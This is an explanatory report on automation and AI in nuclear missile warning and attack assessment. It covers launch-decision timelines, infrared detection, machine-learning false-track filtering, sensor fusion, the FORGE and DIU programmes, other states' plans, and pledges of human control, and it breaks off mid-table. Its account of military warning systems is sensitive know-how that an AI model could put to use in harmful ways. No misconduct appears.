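# AI in nuclear early warning and attack assessment, and how far human-control norms reach

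## How missile warning and attack assessment work

Early warning means detecting missile launches and reporting them before the missiles arrive. Attack assessment means judging whether a warning reflects a real attack and, if so, determining its type, size, origin and target. Both are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, computers and communication links a state uses to detect an attack and direct its nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that American NC3 has about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

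Computers have done much of the work of missile warning and attack assessment for decades, and machine learning is now being introduced. Several nuclear-armed states have promised that a human will make any decision to use nuclear weapons. But a president deciding whether to retaliate relies on a report rather than on the sensor data itself, and software has helped produce that report at every stage, from picking a heat source out of the background to predicting where a missile will land. This raises the question of whether a launch decision is under human control when software determines what the human is told. The physicist Richard Garwin, quoted in Sankaran's *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (2019), thought that the American system already left the leader "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors and the communication systems". He was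 criticizing a system of satellites, radars and conventional computing, so the problem is older than machine learning.

### One launch through the American system

The most detailed public timetable for a Russian launch comes from *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019). It is an unofficial reconstruction by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who spent his later career studying nuclear command. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) takes its early timings from Blair, so it is not an independent check on them, but it adds interviews with Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs American nuclear forces.

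| Minutes after launch | Step in Blair's timetable |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the missile's hot plume and sends the data to warning teams |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear missile threatens North America |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call in the advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat and the options |
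| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; computers update the predicted impact areas |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–22 | The president gives an order, the Pentagon transmits it and the crews authenticate it |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

The satellites belong to the Space-Based Infrared System, which watches the whole Earth for the heat of large rocket engines. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) burns its engines for only four to seven minutes, so the satellites must detect it enough times in that period to form a track. Because a single hot spot could have many causes, software links successive detections into one moving object with a position, a speed and a heading, and calculates the launch point from these. Two satellites that view the same plume from different angles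 fix its position in three dimensions.

Much of what outsiders know about the next steps comes from a 2011 STRATCOM instruction, which Hayes (2026) obtained under freedom-of-information law and examined in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. STRATCOM may have replaced the instruction since. Under it, a control station in Colorado combines the satellite data into event reports and sends them to the warning centres. The main recipients are STRATCOM in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. When warning American forces overseas of shorter-range missiles, an operator must take two separate actions to release a report in peacetime, to guard against accidental release. The site commander may reduce this to one action in a crisis.

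Radar confirmation comes later, because a missile must rise above the horizon before a radar can detect it. Five large radars, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, have a range of about 3,000 miles. They track the missile by its radio echo, so they can follow it after its engines burn out. Warning staff then correlate the two sources by deciding whether the radar and satellite tracks belong to the same object.

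Officials call this practice dual phenomenology. They seek confirmation from two independent sensor types that work on different physical principles, usually infrared and radar. Glare from the sun may deceive an infrared sensor, but it should not produce a radar echo at the same place and time. This protects against faults in the sensors, but not in the computers and displays that both streams of data share, where a fault can make it look as if an attack is coming from every direction at once. In November 1979, for example, NORAD's computers indicated a large Soviet strike that satellite data, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, did not confirm. In Blair's timetable, the president hears of the threat between the fourth and ninth minutes, and the radars report from the tenth. The president therefore first hears of the threat on the basis of infrared data alone, and Knight-Boyle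 notes that a president could order a launch before the ground radars have reported.

NORAD's commander is formally responsible for validating and characterizing a possible attack and warning the US and Canadian governments. Officers hold a series of conference calls to support that judgement. *Defensive Watch*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how this worked in the Cold War. Foreign launches routinely set off a missile display conference between the Pentagon, NORAD and the bomber and missile command, and NORAD's duty director quickly told the others whether the launch threatened North America. Only if it might did they hold a threat assessment conference, with more senior people on the line. Kehler describes the present arrangement similarly, as activity that builds "from the bottom up". Specialists first try to confirm the event, then the defense secretary or the chairman of the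 Joint Chiefs of Staff joins, and the president comes in if they think it necessary. In a massive surprise attack, the duty officers would skip most of this and call the president at once, so the cases with the least time also get the fewest human checks between the sensors and the decision.

### The minutes left for a decision

Missiles launched from Russian territory take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines close to the coast take perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). Sankaran gives a range of eight to 35 minutes, depending on the trajectory.

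In Blair's breakdown of the half-hour, detection, assessment and the briefing take the first ten minutes. Authenticating and sending the order, unlocking the missiles and firing them in sequence take the last ten. If the first warheads land after 27 minutes, the president has seven minutes to decide. The Congressional Research Service gives a similar figure of less than ten minutes.

A missile with a 15-minute flight does not fit this schedule. Carrying out an order takes ten minutes, which leaves five for everything before it, and Blair allots four of those to detection and the first confidence report. By his figures, the president would have about a minute to decide, though officers could compress some steps. Radar would not have confirmed the attack by then unless the missile's path brought it into view early.

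These deadlines bind only a government that wants to fire before the incoming warheads land. This policy, called launch on warning, means firing nuclear weapons after detecting an attack but before it arrives, so that the enemy cannot destroy them on the ground. The Carnegie Moscow Center (2015) distinguishes it from a first strike and from retaliation after the attack has landed. A president may always choose to wait, and the Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015) records that American officials have usually played down launch on warning in favour of retaliation after an attack. But they have kept the option, so the warning system has to support it. Because that leaves so little time, saving a few minutes of analysis looks very valuable to the people who run the system, and a mistake in analysis would be very hard to catch.

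### Four questions about one signal

The warning system has to determine, roughly in this order, whether something is there, what it is, whether it is an attack, and what the attacker is trying to do. Automation suits the early steps much better than the late ones.

Detecting a launch requires telling a signal from noise. STRATCOM's instruction lists aurora, solar glare and interference among the things that can resemble a launch. Any detector needs a threshold for reporting a signal. Lowering it produces more false alarms, which are warnings of an attack that is not happening, while raising it increases the risk of a missed attack, in which the warning of real missiles comes too late or not at all. STRATCOM treats this balance as adjustable but accepts that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". It also sets the balance differently for different users. Commanders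 in a war zone, who may have only a few minutes to get troops under cover, have chosen what the instruction calls "assured" warning, which is fast and tolerates more false reports. Warning of an attack on the United States must be unambiguous. The same satellites and control station supply both kinds of warning, so Hayes warns that bad data could affect both at once.

The system classifies the track as a missile, a satellite, debris or clutter. It relies mostly on physical evidence: speed, path, brightness and a comparison with the catalogue of known objects in orbit. Classification can go wrong. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* recounts that in October 1979 a radar in Oregon registered an object from space as a submarine-launched missile, and officers convened a threat assessment conference.

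A correctly identified missile may not be part of an attack. States also test missiles, launch satellites and fire at each other in regional wars. Hayes cites a figure of six to twenty missiles in an uneventful shift at the Colorado station, and wars can produce hundreds in a day. In testimony on openparliament.ca, NORAD's deputy commander told Canadian parliamentarians that after detecting a missile, NORAD separately determines "whether or not this missile is an attack or something else", such as a research shot, and that everything afterwards follows from that assessment. Sensors can help with the assessment once they have tracked enough of the flight. A declassified memorandum from the National Security Archive describes Soviet launches from the Kurile Islands, which were not unusual in themselves. The possible impact area of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A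 threat conference met and ended after five minutes, when the tracks showed both missiles coming down in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory.

Often, though, officers have to assess a warning before the track is complete, and their assessment then depends on context. Analysts distinguish tactical warning, which begins once missiles are in flight, from strategic warning, which comes from signs hours to weeks ahead that an adversary is preparing to attack, such as submarines leaving port or leaders moving to shelters. Sankaran writes that NORAD weighs the satellite and radar data against current geostrategic intelligence. Knight-Boyle likewise expects officers to be more willing to notify the president if other intelligence supports the alarm, especially if the country is already in a crisis. This is reasonable, since an attack is more likely in a crisis. But it also means that wrong intelligence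 can mislead the assessment as badly as a wrong sensor reading, and that a faulty track officers would dismiss in a calm week could go all the way up the chain in a tense one.

People have to infer the attacker's purpose, because no instrument can measure it. They rely on attack characterization, the part of the assessment that describes the missile types, numbers, launch points and predicted impact points. A few missiles might mean a limited strike, an accident or a false alarm, while hundreds heading for missile silos would suggest an attempt to disarm the country. A missile's track does not show whether its warhead is nuclear or whether a second wave will follow. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov made this kind of inference in 1983, when he judged a satellite alert false partly because he reasoned that nobody starts a war with only five missiles.

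Human judgement therefore matters most on questions of meaning and purpose. But people base that judgement on a count, a classification and an impact area that software has produced, and if the count is wrong, sound reasoning about it leads to a wrong conclusion. Hayes objects for a related reason to STRATCOM's repeated demand for "unambiguous" information. He argues that real information is usually degraded, and that procedures that assume otherwise can mislead the people who rely on them.

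### Rules, learned patterns and language models

"Software" and "AI" cover techniques that behave quite differently in such a system. Rule-based software follows instructions that people wrote in advance, such as to report a possible launch if a heat source exceeds a set brightness for a set time. Aircraft autopilots work this way (Hruby and Miller, 2021, *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*). Engineers can trace an output back to a rule, but the software fails in situations for which nobody wrote one. In machine learning, engineers give a program many examples, such as recordings of launches and of harmless heat sources, and the program adjusts its internal parameters until it can tell them apart. Its output is a statistical estimate. The program may pick up patterns that no engineer could have written down, but often nobody can say why it gave a particular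 answer, and it can fail abruptly on cases unlike its training examples. Hruby and Miller note that real data on early-warning failures is scarce, so developers would have to simulate it. A language model is a machine-learning system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can summarize intelligence reports, answer questions about them or draft a briefing, but its typical failure is a fluent, false statement.

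Rules and trained classifiers are mostly used on sensor data, to determine whether something is there and what it is. Language models are used on reports and arguments, so their errors would enter the assessment when officers are judging whether they face an attack and what the attacker wants. A mistaken sentence in a summary is also harder to check against physics than a mistaken track.

### Other nuclear-armed states

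Russia's system has the same general design but thinner coverage from space. Its satellites send data to one centre south-west of Moscow and another in the Far East, which process it and pass it to a command centre at Solnechnogorsk. *Early warning* (2026), on Pavel Podvig's website about Russian nuclear forces, counts six launches of the current generation of satellites since 2015. Four of the satellites may have been working in January 2026, but reliable detection would probably need ten. Even the figure of four is uncertain, because observers outside the Russian government have to infer whether a satellite is working from how it keeps its orbit. The radar network is much more complete, with stations around the country and one in Belarus. If the satellites fail, Russian officers must rely on radar alone, which detects a missile later in its flight.

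Analysts disagree about whether Russia would launch on warning. The Carnegie Moscow Center saw no reason to think that either Moscow or Washington had given up the option. Another reading of the record is that Soviet planners chose in the early 1970s to absorb a strike before retaliating, and that building warning radars did not by itself change that.

China is now building a capability of this sort. The main public source is the Pentagon's annual report, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*. The Pentagon estimates that Chinese satellites in geosynchronous orbit can detect an ICBM within about 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes, with large ground radars to corroborate it. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the Pentagon also judges in the report that China has probably loaded more than 100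 silos with missiles meant for an "early warning counterstrike", which is essentially launch on warning. These estimates come from a rival of China and do not establish how Chinese officers would divide the assessment between people and machines.

Britain, which has a smaller arsenal, draws on the American system. It hosts one of the five radars and a satellite relay station, and STRATCOM's instruction lists a British operations centre among those that receive its warnings. Britain also has less need to act on them quickly, because it keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, which an attacker cannot easily find. India and Pakistan are under more pressure to act quickly because they are neighbours. A missile between them may fly for only a few minutes, which leaves little time for an American-style sequence of conferences.

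Public information about even the American system is incomplete. STRATCOM redacted its measures of warning performance from the 2011 instruction before releasing it, and Hayes found no current public figure for how many events the warning centres detect and dismiss each day.

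## What AI does in missile warning today

Missile warning has been partly automated almost since it began. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini 2023), a study for the European Leadership Network think tank, recounts that the United States and the Soviet Union both automated parts of early warning during the Cold War to get radar data to officials sooner and give them more time to deliberate. Both countries found the systems prone to false alarms and kept people in place to verify the data. Those early systems followed written rules, while newer software learns from recorded data. Its use in sorting false tracks from real ones is fairly well documented. There is much less public evidence about its other tasks, and most of it comes from military press offices and contractors, who have reasons to describe their products favourably.

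The table lists the main American systems and ideas that public documents describe. "Fielded" means that a military unit has accepted the system for operational use.

| System | Task | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FORGE, the Space Force's new ground system | Detecting and tracking launches in satellite data | Fielded with one squadron since September 2025; due to support the main strategic warning squadron by early 2027 |
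| Northrop Grumman's False Track Reduction | Separating real missile tracks from false ones | In development when last reported; due in early 2025, with no known notice of acceptance |
| Long Range Discrimination Radar, Alaska | Telling dangerous objects from harmless ones in flight | Fielded for missile warning; no public claim that it uses AI |
| Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | Fusing sensor data with intelligence reports | Solicited; bids were due on 24 September 2026 |
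| Tool to identify a missile's type | Attack characterization | Proposed |

### Finding a launch against cloud and sunlight

An infrared satellite repeatedly measures the brightness of each patch of the Earth in its view. Nearly all the light it detects comes from sunlit cloud tops, warm ground, fires and other sources besides missiles. Software usually estimates how bright each pixel should be if nothing is happening, based on the pixel's recent history and its neighbours. It then subtracts that estimate from the new image, divides the difference by the pixel's normal variation, and reports the pixel if the result exceeds a threshold. A large rocket in a clear sky stands out at once, but a small one, or one still under cloud, may barely exceed the normal variation.

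A small change in the detection threshold can greatly change the number of false detections. In a million-pixel image whose only variation is normally distributed random noise, a threshold of five standard deviations would produce about one false detection every three or four images. A threshold of four would produce about 32 in every image. Real backgrounds are harder because the edges of sunlit clouds drift and glint in ways that random noise does not.

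Machine learning can replace the hand-made model of the background. Engineers train a neural network on many image sequences, some containing launches, and the network learns to distinguish the brightening patterns of rocket plumes from those of moving clouds. If the training works, the software can detect dimmer launches without mistaking more clouds for launches.

Matt McHugh, executive director of SciTec, which wrote FORGE's processing software, said that image processing, signal detection and "AI/ML throughout the stack" were "dramatically increasing the sensitivity of the system" (quoted in Oxford, 2025, *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system*). Operators could therefore detect stealthier threats sooner and follow them for longer. McHugh gave no measurements and did not say which steps use learned models or how much of the claimed improvement comes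 from them.

John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. Unless the new software rejects background as well as it finds dim objects, better detection therefore means that real tracks must be better sorted from false ones afterward.

### Linking detections into tracks

A single detection is only a bright point. Tracking software estimates the object's position and speed, predicts where it should appear in the next image, and looks for a detection within a margin of error around that spot. If it finds one, it uses the new position to correct its estimate. If it finds two, it can keep both possibilities until later images show which is wrong.

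Random noise seldom forms a consistent path, so linking removes most of it. The remaining false tracks tend to come from things that persist or move, such as drifting glare. Learned models could improve the prediction step. A rocket accelerates harder as it burns off fuel, and its brightness changes when one stage drops away and the next ignites, so a rule that assumes steady motion will fit it badly. SciTec's claim about the whole stack would presumably cover tracking, but McHugh's statement contains no detail on how the tracking works.

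### Sorting real tracks from false ones

The best-documented use of machine learning is in track classification. Personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, according to an official Space Force article, *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023). These figures imply only five or six real events a month, which is hard to reconcile with the six to twenty missiles per shift that Hayes cites for the Colorado station, so the two sources may be counting different things. On either count, operators spend much of their time on false alarms.

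Anita McCorvey, a Space Force civilian who manages upkeep of the warning satellites, proposed using machine learning to cut this load. Her team won $3 million in an internal competition toward the project's $5.4 million budget. Northrop Grumman is the developer of the software, called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. It describes each track by dozens of features, including motion, speed and altitude. Developers train it on operational records to identify which combinations of features went with real missiles and which with false tracks. It then assesses each new track in real time.

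In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the method removed 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding a real event. If it did as well in service, operators would face about 1,300 false tracks a month instead of 6,500, or roughly 240 for each real event. Sodders does not say how many of the tracks in the study were real, so it is hard to judge how much confidence the absence of misses deserves. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* links the figure to the Space-Based Infrared System's geosynchronous satellites, which stay above the equator. The system also has sensors in highly elliptical orbits.

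Published accounts differ on what happens to a track that the software rejects. Sodders describes the aim as reducing the false events "presented to operators", which suggests that operators would never see some of them. Stengel told C4ISRNET that the software would flag a doubtful track and still show it to the operator, who would make the decision. Perhaps the software would hide the obviously false tracks and show the doubtful ones. An operator can overrule software that only labels tracks, but not software that removes them before anyone sees them. A state could use software that removes tracks and still keep a promise that a human will decide on any launch.

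Developers also have to update the software's training scenarios whenever a country modifies a missile or fields a new one, Stengel said. A classifier may therefore be least accurate on missiles that nobody has yet observed in flight.

The Space Force planned to accept the project for operational use by the second quarter of fiscal year 2025 (January to March 2025), but no notice of acceptance appears to be public. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), a commentary for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, still describes the project only as software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024. The project may be late, cancelled or in service without an announcement.

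### Combining sensors

Sensor fusion starts by converting measurements to a common time reference and coordinate system. Software then decides which measurements belong to the same object and combines them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. If one sensor locates an object to within about one kilometre and another to within three, the standard formula weights each by the inverse square of its error. The first therefore counts nine times as much as the second, and the combined error is about 0.95 kilometres. This formula is old, and it is reliable as long as both measurements are of the same object. Learned models are more useful for matching measurements to objects than for combining them, particularly when many objects fly close together.

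Space Force officials want FORGE to correlate data from more kinds of sensors. Sodders's article *Sense, Make Sense, Win* quotes Colonel Stevie Medeiros describing how a satellite detection could be correlated with data from a ground radar. Lieutenant Colonel Dan Groller, the programme's manager, says in the article that FORGE will take in ground-sensor data in the future, such as data from the large early-warning radars.

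Sensor fusion makes the picture more complete, but it could weaken dual phenomenology, which relies on two independent sensors agreeing. If software merges infrared and radar data into a single confidence score, an officer who sees a high score may not know whether one sensor or both reported a missile. At a workshop that Saltini describes, experts from five nuclear-armed states wanted separate warning systems that do not all depend on the same AI data sources, so that one could check another. A fused display could preserve the two-sensor check by showing each sensor's report beside the combined result.

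In TWZ's *U.S. Must Fuse Missile Warning And Defense To Defeat Future Threats*, the deputy commander of US Space Command explains that a single radar can watch an object in orbit, warn of a missile and later supply the track for an interceptor. Software written for missile defence could therefore also affect missile warning. In 2020 the contractor TSC was developing machine learning to screen out harmless objects and signals that missile defence radars pick up, according to an award summary on inknowvation. The summary describes a prototype that worked on a substitute problem and a second phase to adapt it to real systems.

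### Describing the attack

Much of attack characterization needs no AI. Once a ballistic missile's engines stop, gravity largely determines its path, and software can calculate the impact point from the missile's position and velocity. But for an ICBM, an error of one metre per second in the measured speed at burnout can move the predicted impact point by several kilometres, which may be enough to make an attack on a silo look like an attack on a nearby town.

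Hypersonic glide weapons are harder to assess because they can manoeuvre after the boost phase, so an early track does not show where they will land. A model trained on past flights could estimate likely destinations, but few people outside the countries that build these weapons have observed many flights.

Identifying the missile type is a better fit for pattern recognition. Agahi suggests comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. The brightness of the plume over time depends on the engines and the number of stages, so it can help identify the missile. In *The Guardian’s Edge*, Space Systems Command, the Space Force's purchasing arm, says AI tools "could include" an application that helps operators "instantly determine what type of missile they are tracking". This is a proposal and does not show that such a tool exists.

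After the boost phase, missile warning systems must distinguish warheads from spent stages, debris and decoys. Combat Forces Command, the Space Force's operational command, has accepted a radar in Alaska that does this for missile warning and tracking. The command credits the radar's performance to "proven ballistic missile defense algorithms". These may or may not include machine learning, so the radar is poor evidence that missile warning uses AI, but it shows that automated classification is already part of the system.

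### Spotting a faulty sensor

Agahi also proposes using AI to check sensor readings for unusual patterns that suggest a malfunction. A program would learn what is normal, such as the usual noise level, the number of hot spots, and how closely two satellites agree when they view the same area, and would flag any large departure. Hruby and Miller point to a shortage of real data on warning failures, but this would be less of a problem here because developers could train the program mostly on ordinary data, which is plentiful.

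A detector that measures only how abnormal the data is could not distinguish a broken circuit from a nuclear attack, since either could cause a sudden jump from no missiles to two hundred. It would have to be combined with a test of the equipment or with data from a sensor that does not share the suspect part. Agahi names no warning system that already uses AI for this purpose.

### How far FORGE has got

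FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution) collects infrared data from satellites, processes it and passes the results to users. *Acquiring Minds Episode 14* (Fountaine, Isler and Kane, 2026), an official video, presents it as a source of "early missile warning and attack notifications" for American forces and allies. The programme consists of a computing framework, data-processing software, ground stations, and a "command and control" system that controls satellites, not nuclear forces. Space Force officials expected it to be fully working in 2028, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force FORGEing ahead with missile warning ground system* (2025).

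The main reason for the new system is the volume of data. The Space Force plans large groups of satellites in low and medium orbits, which can follow a missile for more of its flight than the older satellites could. Groller said the old ground system could not process so much data. Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reported on 1 October that the Space Force had already retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, the predecessor of the present infrared satellites.

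If the contractor's account is right, FORGE's AI reached an operational unit on 23 September 2025, when the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted the second delivery. That delivery put SciTec's processing software onto hardware the squadron had accepted in April 2024. Space Operations Command announced that the delivery would improve speed, accuracy and protection against cyberattack. Space Systems Command reported better sensor processing, longer tracking and faster detection, but neither command mentioned AI in its announcement.

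The claim that FORGE uses AI therefore comes from SciTec. In addition to McHugh's statement, a later release about adding data from another satellite quoted the company's president, David Simenc, as saying that it was using AI and machine learning to process data "across all orbits in real time". SciTec holds a $259 million FORGE contract and has a commercial interest in saying that its software uses AI. But it also knows what is in the software, and the government has had no obvious reason to go into such detail. Some machine learning is probably in operational use, but there is no public information on what it does or how much the warnings depend on it.

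Sodders writes in *Sense, Make Sense, Win* that the centre where FORGE first entered service supplies battlefield awareness and technical intelligence for events in a particular region. The round-the-clock "no-fail" mission belongs to the 2nd Space Warning Squadron, which FORGE was to support by early 2027. According to the public record, then, the new software is being used first for regional warning, with national warning to follow. Regional use will give the Space Force useful experience, but it tolerates more false reports, so software tuned for it would need retuning for national warning.

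### The Defense Innovation Unit's request

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial companies, asked for one tool to cover several of these tasks. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* calls for AI software that turns scattered sensor data into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. It states that existing tools struggle to distinguish objects that fly close together, follow emerging threats and keep models of those threats current.

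The software takes in an unusually broad range of data, including live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports. It is meant to find relationships in the data that human analysts could not, and to predict threatening behaviour. It must also improve detection, classification and attribution, which here means assigning an event to a particular actor, platform or pattern. These are tasks of attack assessment, and attribution goes well beyond deciding whether a hot spot is a rocket.

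Speed is a central requirement. The software must display new data, or make it available to a query, within five seconds of its arrival, with a goal of two seconds. It must handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute in normal conditions and bursts of about five gigabytes, roughly 170 to 250 times as much. These limits apply to the computing, not to how quickly a person must approve anything. In Blair's timetable, the warning teams have about three minutes between the first detection and their report. Quick processing could leave them more of that time to think, unless commanders use the time saved to shorten the schedule.

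How much a person would check depends on the mode of use. DIU wants alerts that carry confidence scores and can support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". These terms usually mean that an analyst in the loop must act before the process continues, a human on the loop watches and can intervene, and an automated workflow continues without either. DIU also asks for both operator displays and direct machine-to-machine links that drive automated command-and-control processes. It leaves the choice of mode to later users, so the same product could be used with close supervision or almost none.

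Some of the requirements would help people check the output. Results must come with transparent reasoning, confidence scores and a record of where the data came from, and vendors must document their models and their training and test data for government evaluation. DIU will also favour vendors who can use synthetic data to test future threats and who can show measured gains over existing systems. A confidence score is useful only if it is accurate, but the published requirements set no minimum accuracy or maximum rate of false alerts.

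The solicitation does not mention nuclear weapons or say that the tool will feed nuclear attack assessment. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, treats it as a missile defence project, while Agahi discusses it as an example of what AI might do for nuclear early warning. Peck's reading is closer to the text, but Agahi's concern is reasonable because missile defence and missile warning share sensors, and a fused picture built for one could easily reach people who work on the other.

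There was no sign of an award by early October 2026, two weeks after bids closed. Vendors first have to pitch and provide cost estimates. If a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon may give the same company a production contract without further competition, so the choice of prototype could have lasting effects.

### What a language model could add

Suppose satellite data indicate a launch from a region where an adversary has been holding exercises. A language model could summarize the day's intelligence reports in a paragraph, answer a commander who asks whether the same site had launched test missiles that year, and draft the assessment that goes up the chain of command. For each task, software would retrieve the relevant documents and the model would generate text from them.

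Summarising reports for a commander would be a different job from classifying a signal. The false-track software has a narrow task, and its developers can test it against tens of thousands of past tracks whose true nature they know. Nobody has a comparable set of correct assessments of nuclear missile attacks, because no such attack has happened. Testers could check whether each sentence in a summary matches its source, but it would be harder to check whether the summary left out a report that should have changed the commander's mind, because that depends on a judgement about what was important.

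A model may use either "consistent with a test" or "possibly a test" for the same evidence, though the two phrases could give a commander quite different impressions of a launch. The model's answer can also depend on the question. A commander who asks for signs of an attack may get a list of them, with less about the signs that point the other way.

The military already has general-purpose language models. *The Guardian's Edge* sets out a Space Force plan with three levels of AI, which Edwards (2026) reported in March in *Space Force Adopts AI Framework to Strengthen Decision-Making*. The first level is general tools, comparable to a word processor, that the whole department can use. At the second, the Space Force would train such models on a profession's documents, with procurement as the main example. The third is custom tools built for one unit's mission, which would include the missile-type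 application. Nothing in the plan places a language model in missile warning. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* describes language-model assistants that look for faults in a new missile interceptor's flight software long before any launch, but do not judge warnings.

The DIU request comes closer to calling for a language model. The software must read classified reports written in ordinary prose and link them to radar tracks, and a vendor in 2026 would very likely use a language model to read them. But DIU does not require one, and it also lists knowledge graphs, which store facts as linked entries, among the acceptable techniques.

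None of these official documents, company statements or press reports shows a language model in any country's nuclear warning chain. This is only weak evidence that none exists, since states keep the details of these systems secret. Claims about language models advising on incoming missiles therefore currently describe a possibility rather than a known practice.

### Warning before the launch

AI may have more influence on strategic warning. Analysts have long looked for attack preparations in satellite photographs, intercepted signals and reports of troop movements. Image-recognition software can count mobile launchers at a base and flag any that have left. Other programs learn a base's normal routine and report changes, or combine many such indicators into a forecast. The potential benefits Saltini lists include detecting launch preparations in satellite images and predicting threats from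 troop movements and supply lines.

These forecasts could affect a nuclear decision without being connected to the tactical warning system, because NORAD's officers would weigh them along with the sensor data when a track is ambiguous.

Some American planners want to use such warning to stop missiles before they fly, an approach they call "left of launch" because it comes before launch on a timeline that runs from left to right. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the public use of the term to a 2014 memo between the chiefs of the US Army and Navy, which presented the approach as a cheaper and more sustainable addition to missile defence. The methods now include cyberattack, sabotage and strikes on launchers. About five years after the memo, a Pentagon review added attack operations to missile defence policy, alongside interceptors and the protection of likely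 targets. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that this amounted to a first-strike capability, and that Russia and China would not accept the American description of it as defensive.

The magazine's main example is Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million US Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions. It reportedly tracks North Korean missile launches for a government client. In 2023 the company's product made about 32,000 predictions, of which 25,000 (78 per cent) were accurate. That figure is almost impossible to interpret without knowing what the predictions were. A program that predicted "no missile launch tomorrow" every day would nearly always be right but would be useless as a warning. Rhombus also claims that it helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that others could have mistaken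 for nuclear preparations. If true, this is a good argument for such tools, since it shows that better intelligence can prevent false alarms as well as detect real threats.

The New Republic's account, which is openly critical of the technology, shows that the military wants to act before launch and that companies sell it AI forecasts. It infers from Rhombus's work that commanders could use the company's forecasts to plan attacks on nuclear missiles, but it does not show that they do. A false alarm about a missile in flight ends by the predicted impact time at the latest, when nothing lands. But a false forecast that an adversary is about to launch might lead a state to attack first, and then nobody would find out that the forecast was wrong.

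### Russia, China, France and Britain

Much less is public about other nuclear-armed states. The best comparison is Saltini's from November 2023, which draws on surveys of Chinese, French, Russian and British writing that her organisation commissioned from non-governmental experts. It records interest in AI for early warning rather than systems in service.

France has made the most direct official statements of the four states. They describe AI as useful for processing information, improving early warning and cross-referencing intelligence from several sources. Chinese official sources stress the need for better strategic early warning, but mainly experts connect this need with AI, through data collection and threat identification. For Britain, Saltini found that some experts favour AI for detecting and predicting threats. The British government's statements concern related tasks, such as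 fusing data and identifying objects.

The evidence on Russia comes entirely from experts. They see potential for AI to detect threats quickly and predict the damage from an attack. They describe some uses as current, including the surveillance and protection of fixed and mobile sites, and support for routine decisions and combat management. They describe others as possibilities, such as planning retaliation and sending launch orders semi-automatically. Guarding a missile base is a different task from judging whether an attack is under way, so these reports do not show that Russia uses machine learning for attack assessment.

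Chinese analysts have been more cautious than China's general enthusiasm for military AI might suggest. Saltini reports that they consider the technology too immature to support nuclear decisions and worry about false or tampered data and shorter decision times. They also fear that an adversary with AI-enabled nuclear command systems could threaten China's ability to retaliate, which gives China a reason to develop the same technology despite those doubts.

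## What states have promised about human control

Governments that promise human control over nuclear weapons mostly use one of two formulas. Some promise that humans will decide whether to use the weapons (a launch-decision norm). Others promise human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" that decision (the "informing" wording). Software that discards a false track or identifies a missile's type does not decide whether to launch, so only the "informing" wording could apply to it, and only if its work counts as critical.

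Britain, France and the United States used the "informing" wording in a joint statement before the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The United States repeated it in its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the main public account of its nuclear policy. The wording then appeared in an American draft declaration on military AI and in a "blueprint for action" from REAIM, a series of international summits on responsible military AI.

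Later texts are worded differently. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), usually called resolution 80/23, covers nuclear command systems as a whole. In the United States, *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence* is section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a further clause in the draft act for fiscal 2027.

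| Date | Who | Words on human control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Britain, France, United States | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Joint policy statement, not binding |
| October 2022 | United States, Nuclear Posture Review | For "all actions critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or end nuclear use, a human stays "in the loop" | Executive policy, which a president can change |
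| February 2023 | United States, first version of a political declaration on military AI | Same formula as July 2022 | Proposal, not binding |
| November 2023 | United States and dozens of other states, final version | No sentence on nuclear weapons | Not binding |
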